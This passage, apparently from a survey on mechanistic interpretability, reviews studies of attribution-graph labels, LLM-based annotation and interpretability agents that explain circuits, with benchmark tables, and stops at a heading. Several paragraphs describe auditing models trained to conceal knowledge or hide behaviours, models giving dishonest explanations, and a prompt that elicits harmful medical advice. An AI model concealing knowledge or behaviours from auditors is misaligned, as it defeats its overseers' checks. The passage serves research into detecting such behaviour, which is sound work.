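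Experiments on Llama tested whether the labels matched the groups' effects on its answers. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas". Both effects fit the labels, although most groups had little effect on their own.

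The labels worked less well on a prompt that sometimes makes Llama give dangerous medical advice. The team divided the relevant neurons into 20 groups and changed each group's activity. The table shows how often the model gave harmful advice in four cases. Without intervention, the rate was 28%.

| Label | Activity set to zero | Activity doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
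| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing the "pills safety redirect" group made harmful advice much more common, as its label suggests. But removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it, both the opposite of what the labels suggest. The labels may correctly describe what the neurons respond to or which next word they make more likely, and still be misleading about how the neurons affect a whole reply.

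### Annotation by a language model

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) try the simplest approach and ask a language model to do what the human annotator does. GPT-5 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, describes each feature using five texts that activate the feature and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then uses these descriptions to sort the features into named supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features. Finally, it merges supernodes that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones. Annotation costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for one with around 585 features.

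The team compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model reads descriptions of a supernode and ten features, then picks the one feature that belongs to the supernode. In the other, it picks which five of ten texts activate the supernode's features.

| Supernodes | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
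| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |

GPT-5 mini does clearly better than people only when the test uses feature descriptions. This gives it an advantage because it grouped the features using the same kinds of descriptions, while people may have grouped them by their role in the graph, which a description may leave out. When the test uses the actual texts, the human and automatic groups score about the same. Both tests measure whether a group is coherent and recognisable, but a coherent group could still play no part in the answer given by the model being studied.

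A second experiment used 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. It missed relevant features in two of the other cases, and in the third the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it. Because the expected intermediate step was known in advance, this is a stronger test than coherence, but it covers only one simple type of question. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure. The pipeline also ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the edges between features.

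Patel and colleagues treat the labels as hypotheses, which they generate in bulk through automation. They annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had another model rate how interesting each one was, and examined the top ten themselves, two of which seemed worth reporting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features about rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model then named a river, which suggests that it had planned ahead, though the team did not present this as an established result.

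### Whether the graphs are useful

After causal scrubbing was introduced, some researchers proposed testing explanations on downstream tasks. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) tests attribution graphs in roughly this way. Its system uses several language-model agents to answer questions about a model, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. The agents follow connections through the graph over several steps and need no special training. The system did about as well as, or better than, specialised methods that don't use the graph, both at detecting spurious features in the circuits behind probes and at extracting knowledge from models fine-tuned to conceal it.

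This result does not depend on a faithfulness score or on anyone's opinion of the labels. However, comparing the system with specialised methods does not show how much the graph contributed. The same agents might have done well by questioning the model directly, so the most informative baseline would be those agents without the graph.

Experiments with other internal tools show why that baseline matters. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that current mechanistic tools do not give interpretability agents clear gains. They cite *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether such tools help an agent predict a model's behaviour. In one example from that paper, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in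 only 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases from real conversations and turned them into claims that a certain edit would change a certain behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

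- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists active features with their labels.

None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, for either of the two models studied. The result held when agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when another model optimised the prompts and settings overnight. The tools influenced the agents' answers, but helpful and misleading information roughly cancelled out. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

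The survey's summary is broader than the evidence, because Karvonen and colleagues did not test attribution graphs. Graphs supply the kind of causal connection that these tools' outputs lacked, which is a reason to expect graphs to do better. But in earlier studies, all three tools had helped agents look for behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. *Circuit Oracle*'s test of concealed knowledge also used specially trained models, so success there may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

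Even on specially trained models, tools with access to the models' internals give uneven gains. *AuditBench* (2026) measures how often agents identify a hidden behaviour. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models but made almost no difference in another, and the best tools overall used only the model's inputs and outputs. *Pando* (2026) varies whether a model explains its decisions honestly. When the explanations are honest, asking the model works at least as well as any internal method. Otherwise, internal access helps only if the method isolates the features that matter for the decision.

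Attribution graphs are supposed to isolate those features, and researchers could use Karvonen and colleagues' procedure to test whether they do. The procedure's rules bar an agent from intervening on the model, because the agent could then try the edit. Computing a graph for the original conversation would not break that rule.

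## Language-model agents that re-explain published circuits

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Tal Haklay and colleagues had an agent interpret circuits that other researchers had already localized. The agent ran its own experiments to work out what every component does. Haklay and colleagues compared its explanations with those published by human researchers. The agent looked competitive with the experts, but much of the paper explains why such a comparison is weak evidence.

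### How the agent works

The agent is built on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, and studies one component at a time. Its instructions give the component's layer and number, some example prompts and the token position of interest. It has three main tools:

- attention maps, which show how much attention a head pays to each token;
- the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into token probabilities, as if no later layers existed;
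- activation patching with counterfactual prompts, which reports changes in the model's probabilities.

The agent starts with attention and logit-lens results. In each round, it analyses the latest results, writes up to five hypotheses and chooses experiments to distinguish between them. It must use patching, and is instructed to try its own prompts as well as the supplied ones. When the agent considers a hypothesis well supported, it writes a summary of one to three sentences. A language model then uses the findings to group the circuit's components by function.

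One published run concerns head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. In the first three prompts, the head put 81% to 87% of its attention on the right name. The agent's hypotheses ranged from a rule about acts of giving to a preference for names near the start. To distinguish between these hypotheses, the agent tried sentences about talking and listening, reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that name as the recipient.

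This is close to the published label. But the agent also concluded that the head carries information about position rather than particular names, because patching had not transferred specific names. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' evidence that the head copies whatever name it attends to. A grader who looks only for the main idea could miss the conflict.

### Grading against published explanations

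The test covered six circuits:

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms (finishing "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer") | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Coloured objects (naming the colour of an object in a list) | a larger GPT-2 model | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking (naming the contents of a box) | LLaMA-7B | 61 | 4 |

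(The first row leaves out the IOI circuit's eight backup name movers.)

Haklay and colleagues used three accuracy measures. Component functionality accuracy compares each component's description with its published role. Cluster functionality accuracy does the same for groups of components. Component assignment accuracy measures how many components are in the right group after the generated groups are paired with the published ones. GPT-5 judged whether descriptions matched.

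For comparison, a one-shot system gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results and prompted it for an explanation in a single pass. The model could not follow up on any of the results, but this system did about as well as the agent.

The post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports a similar result for labels of individual features. An agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model matched the scores of Delphi, a program that writes labels from a fixed set of examples. Human experts with a full set of tools scored worse than both. Either the extra experiments add little, or the scores don't measure what they add.

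Haklay and colleagues question the scores because they compare only the agent's final explanations with the experts', giving it no direct credit for testing its ideas on new prompts or discarding bad ones. More seriously, experiments on new prompts might show where a published description fails, and an agent that revised its explanation in response would lose points for disagreeing with the experts.

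### When the published label is wrong

Some published labels are inaccurate. In Pythia-160M's IOI circuit, Haklay and colleagues found that a head labeled "previous-token head" attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head differently might well be right.

The label comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models. They had many checkpoints to cover and used a simple rule for including heads. A head had to score above 10% on a test of its supposed function, and ablating it had to lower the logit difference. A head can pass this rule even if much of its attention goes elsewhere.

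Tigges and colleagues also found that heads change function during training, so a published label can be correct for one checkpoint and wrong for another. Head 4.6 in Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped abruptly at about 30 billion. Haklay and colleagues list the same head as an induction head.

The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem. The published explanation, from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), includes a large group of "value fetcher" heads that supposedly attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and three co-authors had also worked on that paper, so they were re-examining their own labels. They tested 40 of these heads on 500 prompts. The table shows four of the heads.

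| Head | Attends most to the right object | Logit lens puts a wrong object first | Patching raises the right object's probability by at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

A value fetcher should score high in the first column of percentages and low in the other two. Head 18.3 fits the label well, but head 24.5 usually promotes an object from the wrong box, and head 14.13 almost never attends to the right object. Twenty-eight of the 40 heads attended most to the right object less than half the time. These tests have limits, since the logit lens can be misleading when later layers transform a head's output. Still, "value fetcher" seems to describe the group better than it describes many of its members.

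Some heads also have more than one published role. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* lists eight heads as both "position transmitters" and "position detectors". Haklay and colleagues' own table puts head 11.23 in three of the four groups. Component assignment accuracy is hard to interpret for such heads because they have no single correct group.

### Recall and informed guessing

Wang and colleagues' paper has been public since 2022, so the circuit it describes may be in a language model's training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without letting it run experiments or search the web. Claude correctly placed all 16 heads from five of the published groups, and its only mistakes in these groups were two extra duplicate token heads. In its preliminary notes, however, Claude got the task backwards and wrote that the model should predict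 the repeated name.

GPT-5, the judge, had memorized less. It correctly named two of the three main name movers and a few other heads, but it mislabelled two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads and wrongly attributed the research to Anthropic.

The agent's reports showed little sign of this knowledge. Claude never wrote that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, although the one-shot system called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published explanation perfectly, even though Claude could recite most of it. Mistakes and new wording are therefore poor evidence that a model worked out an explanation for itself.

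An agent can also get a good score by guessing plausible steps, even if it doesn't remember the published circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the entity-tracking circuit, it said every time that it didn't know the published findings. But it often guessed a broadly similar method, in which early heads link objects to boxes and later heads look up the right box and copy its contents. Such guesses can succeed because researchers have explained only a few circuits in this detail, and most involve familiar steps such as detecting a repetition or copying a word.

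*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) cites these results and proposes safeguards for its own test, in which a coding model repairs faulty agents. The experimenter would ask the model to identify the fault from a description alone, include new combinations of faults, and always report the model's performance without any explanation method. For circuits, this would mean grading Claude's unaided guesses on the same measures as the agent's explanations. The difference would show how much of the agent's accuracy came from its experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) leaves IOI out of its benchmark because agents might remember it.

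### Adding noise to the results

Haklay and colleagues also tried to measure how much the two systems relied on the experimental results. They ran both on the IOI task again, but mixed each tool's output with a randomly rearranged version of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original result + α × permuted result

At α = 0 the results are real, and at α = 1 they are completely scrambled. The team tested no noise and six noise levels from 0.5 to 1, with three random seeds each. Both systems did clearly worse once α rose above 0.7. If Claude were only reciting from memory, its accuracy should hardly have changed, so memory alone can't explain the systems' normal performance.

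Below that level, accuracy barely fell. This is harder to interpret because, as Haklay and colleagues acknowledge, either recovery of the signal or memory could explain it. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the permutation moves that 0.9 to an unrelated word. At α = 0.7, the unrelated word appears with about 0.63 and "Mary" with about 0.27. A fresh permutation would favour a different unrelated word on the next prompt, while the right name would keep appearing. A careful reader could spot this pattern without knowing the circuit, though it would be easier for someone who already knew about name movers.

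The drop at high noise could also occur because the agent is instructed to base its conclusions only on the results it receives. A model following that instruction might discard a correct memory when the results contradict it, so a large drop doesn't show that memory played no part when the results were genuine.

Researchers could compare this result with one from a circuit that Claude couldn't recall. If Claude tolerated noise similarly there, that would suggest it was relying on the evidence rather than memory. They could also renumber the heads within each layer, which wouldn't affect what the network computes but would stop the agent from looking up "layer 9, head 9" in its memory.

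### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's output. For each pair of heads, the researchers swap the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and separately swap the value and output weights, which determine what it writes to the residual stream.

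They compare the model's next-token probabilities before a swap, p, with those after it, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This averages the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, r = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ r) + ½ KL(q ‖ r)

The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of the square roots for the two swaps:

distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD for the query–key swap + √JSD for the value–output swap)

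For example, if the divergences are 0.04 and 0.16, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3. The team measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the other name movers were closer to name mover 10.0 than heads from other groups were, as the published account predicts.

The silhouette score turns these distances into a grade for a whole grouping. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

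silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, and one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4 scores −0.2. The grouping's score is the average over all heads, and the maximum is 1. Random groupings tend to score below zero because b uses only the nearest other group.

The table gives the results, with the best run in brackets. The last column is Kendall's τ, which measures whether groupings with higher silhouette scores also agree more with the published groups. It is 1 if silhouette score and agreement rank the groupings identically and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

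| Task | Random | Published | Agent | One-shot | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

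(Greater-Than is missing. Its published explanation puts all eight heads in one group, and a silhouette score needs at least two.)

The published groups score higher than random ones on every task, so the measure at least partly reflects function. But their highest score is only 0.21, and on coloured objects they score barely above zero. Heads with the same published label are often far from interchangeable. The agent again has no consistent advantage over the one-shot system. It averages higher on both IOI tasks and lower on the other three.

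Pythia-160M is the exception to the link with published labels (τ = 0.03, p = 0.81). Its circuit includes the doubtful previous-token head, so the labels could be wrong. Another possible reason is that four of its seven published groups contain a single head, which has no group members to be close to and by the usual convention scores 0 regardless of the swap results. Comparing the measure with expert labels can't show which of the two is wrong, and Haklay and colleagues had already shown that those labels are unreliable. For the same reason, the positive correlations on the other tasks are weaker support for the measure.

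A small distance can also have causes other than a shared function. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) replaced the weights of single heads in GPT-2 Medium with those of heads in nearby layers. All 80 replacements left the output almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.005. Some of these pairs probably had different functions. Most single heads probably matter little on ordinary text, and Garcia chose layers already known to be similar. The heads in a published circuit should matter more on their own task, but a head might still look interchangeable with almost any other if other heads can do its work.

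The opposite error can also occur when two heads do the same job in different layers but need their input in different forms, so that swapping them breaks both. Garcia tested whole layers of the model Qwen3-8B and found that which layers appeared redundant depended on whether one layer was copied over another or the two were exchanged.

Haklay and colleagues call their measure a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs. On the acronym task, this would select a grouping that scores 0.30, when the agent's average is −0.02. The score would then no longer be an independent check on the chosen grouping. The measure also does not cover the agent's descriptions, so an agent that grouped the name movers correctly but called them verb detectors would score as well as one that described them correctly.

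## Language-model agents on circuits with known answers

Some of the published labels that Haklay and colleagues used for grading were wrong, and Claude could recite others from memory. In a June 2026 study, Khan and colleagues reduced both problems by testing agents on small networks built to follow a known program. They scored the agents' hypotheses, test plans and code separately. The study is therefore the most direct measurement so far of how well agents propose explanations and how well they check them.

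### A benchmark with an answer key

Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 networks from *InterpBench*, each trained so that chosen components carry the variables of a short program. The networks perform small tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. Each comes with a map from the program's variables to its components, and the team used these maps to write a label and a short note for each of 163 components. The circuits are small, with about two components on average and ten at most.

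| Label | Type of component | Function | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP layer | turns the value at each position into another value | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP layer | merges two or more earlier signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP layer | detects whether a token has some property | 15 |
| Aggregator | attention head | summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Router | attention head | copies content from one position to another | 11 |

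Anyone who knew these counts could label every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator and be right about 104 of the 163 components (64%).

An agent receives the list of components and up to five examples of the network's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It has to label each component, write a sentence describing its role, and work out what the network as a whole does.

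### The running fraction of "x"

Khan and colleagues built an agent called HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), which can run on different language models. It takes one component at a time through three stages:

1. **Observe.** The model plans what to look at, writes Python code to record attention patterns or activations, and summarises the results. It may not intervene on the network yet.
2. **Hypothesize.** The model proposes what the component computes.
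3. **Validate.** The model plans an intervention, such as ablation or activation patching, and states what result it expects if the hypothesis is right. It then runs the experiment and decides whether to support or refute the hypothesis. Its instructions are to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

When a hypothesis is refuted, the model proposes another, up to three per component. If none passes, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. The model receives the five labels only after it has analyzed every component, so they cannot limit its hypotheses.

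One of the networks follows the program that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC. At each position, it outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. In its two-component circuit, the MLP in layer 0 detects each "x" and head 1.2 averages those signals.

HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the MLP layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 units from its outputs for other tokens, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 units apart. It hypothesized that the layer signals whether a token is an "x", and tested this by swapping the layer's outputs between "x" and another token. The normalized effects were about 0.97 in one direction and 0.99 in the other, as expected if the layer carried nearly all of this information. HyVE's final description closely matched the reference note.

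Head 1.2 is harder to describe. One agent wrote that it attends mostly to "x" tokens and outputs the running fraction, whereas in the reference explanation it attends equally to all tokens so far. One plan for testing this head was to ablate it on sequences with different fractions and see how the effect changed with the fraction. That would show that the head contributes to the fraction, but not how it attends. Suppose the head gave each "x" three times as much attention as any other token. If f is the true fraction, the share of attention on "x" tokens would be

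3f / (1 + 2f)

This is 0.60 when f is 1/3 and 0.86 when f is 2/3, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for equal attention. Ablation would have a larger effect at the higher fraction in both cases. Reading the head's attention weights would have been more informative.

### Scores for the finished explanations

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the descriptions 0, 1 or 2 against the reference notes. Khan and colleagues kept the lower of the two scores and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. On a sample, these scores agreed well with those of human raters.

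| Model running HyVE | Correct labels | Description quality | Correct task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Guessing the most common labels would score 64%, and the best label score is only 15 percentage points higher. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, barely exceeds the guessing baseline. Description quality is a harder test, and no model reaches 0.6 on it.

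Task accuracy depends less on understanding the circuit, because an agent may infer the task from the examples. HyVE's final prompt includes an instruction to follow the examples if they conflict with the mechanisms the model has found. This is sensible for naming the task, but it means that a model can name the task correctly after misreading the components.

### Scores for each stage

To find out where the explanations went wrong, Khan and colleagues examined ten tasks with 17 components by hand. They rated from 0 to 2 whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations (grounding) and whether the planned experiment would test it (soundness). The last column gives the share of code runs across the whole benchmark that finished without an error.

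| Model | Grounding of hypotheses | Soundness of test plans | Code success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

A score of 1.94 means 16 of the 17 hypotheses were fully grounded and one was partly grounded. The researchers conclude that strong models usually form reasonable hypotheses, and that most failures come later, from incomplete test plans, broken code or unresolved hypotheses.

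The contrast between the first two columns is less clear than it looks. One author alone rated grounding, while two people rated the test plans and the lower score counted. The two raters often disagreed (κ = 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), so taking the lower score pulls the average down. For example, if one rater gives two plans 2 and 1 and the other gives them 1 and 2, both raters average 1.5, but each plan ends up with a 1. Comparisons within the soundness column are safer, though still based on only 17 components. Two language models that judged all the test plans also ranked GPT-5.4 first and Qwen3-Coder last.

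An agent that draws a modest conclusion from a vague observation also gets full marks for grounding, even if the conclusion is wrong. The three proprietary models earned 97% of the available points for grounding but 46% to 59% for the accuracy of their final descriptions. Better observations might have improved those descriptions as much as better tests would have.

Many of the code failures were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused helper functions, and positions off by one because of the marker at the start of each text. The model could try up to five times per stage, so one error did not necessarily ruin an experiment. Even so, GPT-5.4, which planned the soundest tests, left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini. Better software could prevent many of these errors, but it would not fix a plan like the one for head 1.2, which could run without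 errors and still not answer the main question.

### Removing the observation or the test

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without its observation stage, and then without its validation stage, so that the first hypothesis became the final one.

| Model | Correct task, full | No observation | No validation | Description quality, full | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
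| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 23% | 24% | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Without validation, task accuracy fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, so many first guesses were already good enough. The losses for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Coder are too small to support a conclusion. When the team repeated the full procedure three times on 31 tasks, GPT-5.4's task accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 points. Gemini's varied by only 1 point, so its 14-point loss is probably real.

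These figures measure the value of the tests HyVE attempted, many of which were incomplete or failed to run, so they don't show what a sound test would add. The gain may come from the extra time with the network and extra data about it that validation gives the model, rather than from testing itself. A fairer comparison would replace the validation stage with an equal amount of extra observation.

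The ablation measures how much checking improves the answers, but the main purpose of a check is to show which answers to trust. Suppose an agent's first guesses are right for 60 of 100 components, and its tests pass 55 of the right guesses and 5 of the wrong ones. If the agent finds no better replacements for the guesses that failed, its accuracy stays at 60%. But a researcher who accepts only the guesses that passed will be right 55 times out of 60 (92%). The team could measure this benefit by using the answer key to compare the accuracy of supported and unresolved hypotheses. The team does show that models with fewer unresolved components tend to give better explanations, but those models are also more capable in general.

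Khan and colleagues likewise treat the version without validation only as a diagnostic. They hold that even a correct first guess needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as a mechanistic explanation.

### Claude Code without a fixed procedure

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run experiments on a network but has no built-in procedure for explaining circuits. The team tested it on 31 of the tasks, giving it the same information as HyVE and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both systems scored 76.7% on task accuracy. HyVE did better on labels and descriptions, and its code ran without errors 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Code.

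Manual inspection showed that Claude Code had made a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observations alone, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. Task accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent has tested its explanation, and a reader couldn't tell from the final task descriptions alone. Claude Code was able to run interventions, so explicitly instructing it to do so every time might have removed much of the difference between cases, but this experiment didn't try that.

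### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark's networks are tiny, and every component on an agent's list has a function. For a more realistic test, Khan and colleagues used a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to complete sums such as "A+B+C=". Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had found in *All for One* that the model does the meaningful computation late and only at the last token, after a few middle layers have brought in information from the other tokens. That paper appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the models running HyVE, so those models were unlikely to have been trained on it.

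*All for One* doesn't give a role for each component, so Khan and colleagues wrote reference roles for ten of them based on their own interventions on 99 sums that Llama gets right. They deliberately included four components that seem to carry the answer but that the model can do without.

| Component | Reference role | Llama's accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | brings A to the last token | 19% |
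| Head 15.13 | brings B to the last token | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | brings C to the last token | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | backup for C | 98% |
| Head 16.1 | second backup for C | no drop reported |
| MLP layer 20 | prepares features for the sum | 74% |
| MLP layer 29 | answer-related but redundant | 100% |
| MLP layer 31 | answer-related but redundant | 99% |
| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | answer-related but redundant | 100% each |

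Three people rated the agents' descriptions, and the majority rating counted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight components right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right, two partly right and seven wrong.

In Claude's work on head 16.1, a failed test led to a better hypothesis. Claude first proposed that the head was a main route for C, but rejected this idea when ablating the head did not lower accuracy. It then guessed that the head was a backup that matters only when heads 15.3 and 15.31 are missing. Ablating all three together caused a significant further drop, which supported this guess. An agent that ran only the first test might have concluded that the head did nothing.

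Gemini often mistook signals that correlate with the answer for causes of it. MLP layer 31, for example, could easily be mistaken for a cause, because under the logit lens the right answer was among the layer's top five tokens in 57% of cases. But the layer gave nearly the same boost to A, B, C and the sums of pairs, and the model was right 99% of the time without it.

The instructions may be partly to blame. HyVE's standard prompt describes every listed component as causally relevant to the task, which was misleading about the four redundant components if the team used the same wording here. Ablating one component at a time can also miss backups, as in the IOI circuit. The researchers tested the C heads together for this reason, but their evidence against MLP layers 29 and 31 comes mainly from intervening on one layer at a time, so "redundant" is better supported than "irrelevant".

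Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the main benchmark, so its poor result here suggests that benchmark scores may not carry over to ordinary models, though ten components in one circuit are too few to establish a new ranking. A plausible reason for the difference is that researchers train *InterpBench* networks until swapping the activity of components outside the circuit no longer changes the output on validation data. AgenticInterpBench lists only components that belong to the circuit, so it never penalises an agent for giving a role to a component that isn't needed.

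### Planted faults and newer models

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer models on a related problem with known answers. They took 42 trained networks, the largest with 230 million parameters, and had an agent plant two or three faults in the weights of each. Other agents then had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network to restore its performance by editing weights. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance in 73% of its attempts. The next best model did so in 35%.

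The agents found faults much more easily than they fixed them. Thirteen of the 19 models edited a faulty set of weights or correctly named a faulty layer in at least two thirds of their attempts. This is a lenient standard, since an agent could sometimes name a faulty layer by luck. The most common failure was making a correct edit and then undoing it. In 85% of these cases, the edit had not improved the score.

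The faults were designed so that repairing any one of them alone recovers less than 20% of the lost performance. They behave like the AND gate in circuit search, where restoring a single input does nothing. In one text classifier, both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 repaired the first of two faults and saw no gain. Astra kept the repair because the repaired layers now resembled the healthy ones, and went on to fix the other fault. Claude undid its repair, which was correct, because it relied on a performance check that could not show whether a partial repair was right. Gemini 4 Neon did better with more time, recovering 25% of the lost performance on nine of the problems in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours.

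Newer models can also propose an explanation without running any experiments on the network. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small game-playing networks from scratch. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026), researchers asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate a network that Astra had written for the game Breakout into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code, but they could not run the network or simulate the game. Each model's program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Their accounts of the hidden units also matched the design that Astra had described when it wrote the network, in which two units track the ball's direction and four predict where it will land.

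In this experiment, proposing and checking were completely separate, but the network was unusually easy to read because Astra had designed it as a set of rules, and most weights in such networks are zero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, Astra could work out where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did.

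## Automated review of interpretability research

In HyVE, a single model proposed each hypothesis, planned the test and judged the result, and its plans often could not settle the question. Researchers can instead give the finished work to a different agent for review. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (November 2025), Chenhao Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and interventions can test many of the claims. Tan argued that review had become the field's bottleneck. General-purpose agents such as Claude Code could already search for circuits when told to, but reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it was harder. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes a similar claim about science as a whole.

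Reviewers often lack the material they need. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

### MechEvalAgent's checklist

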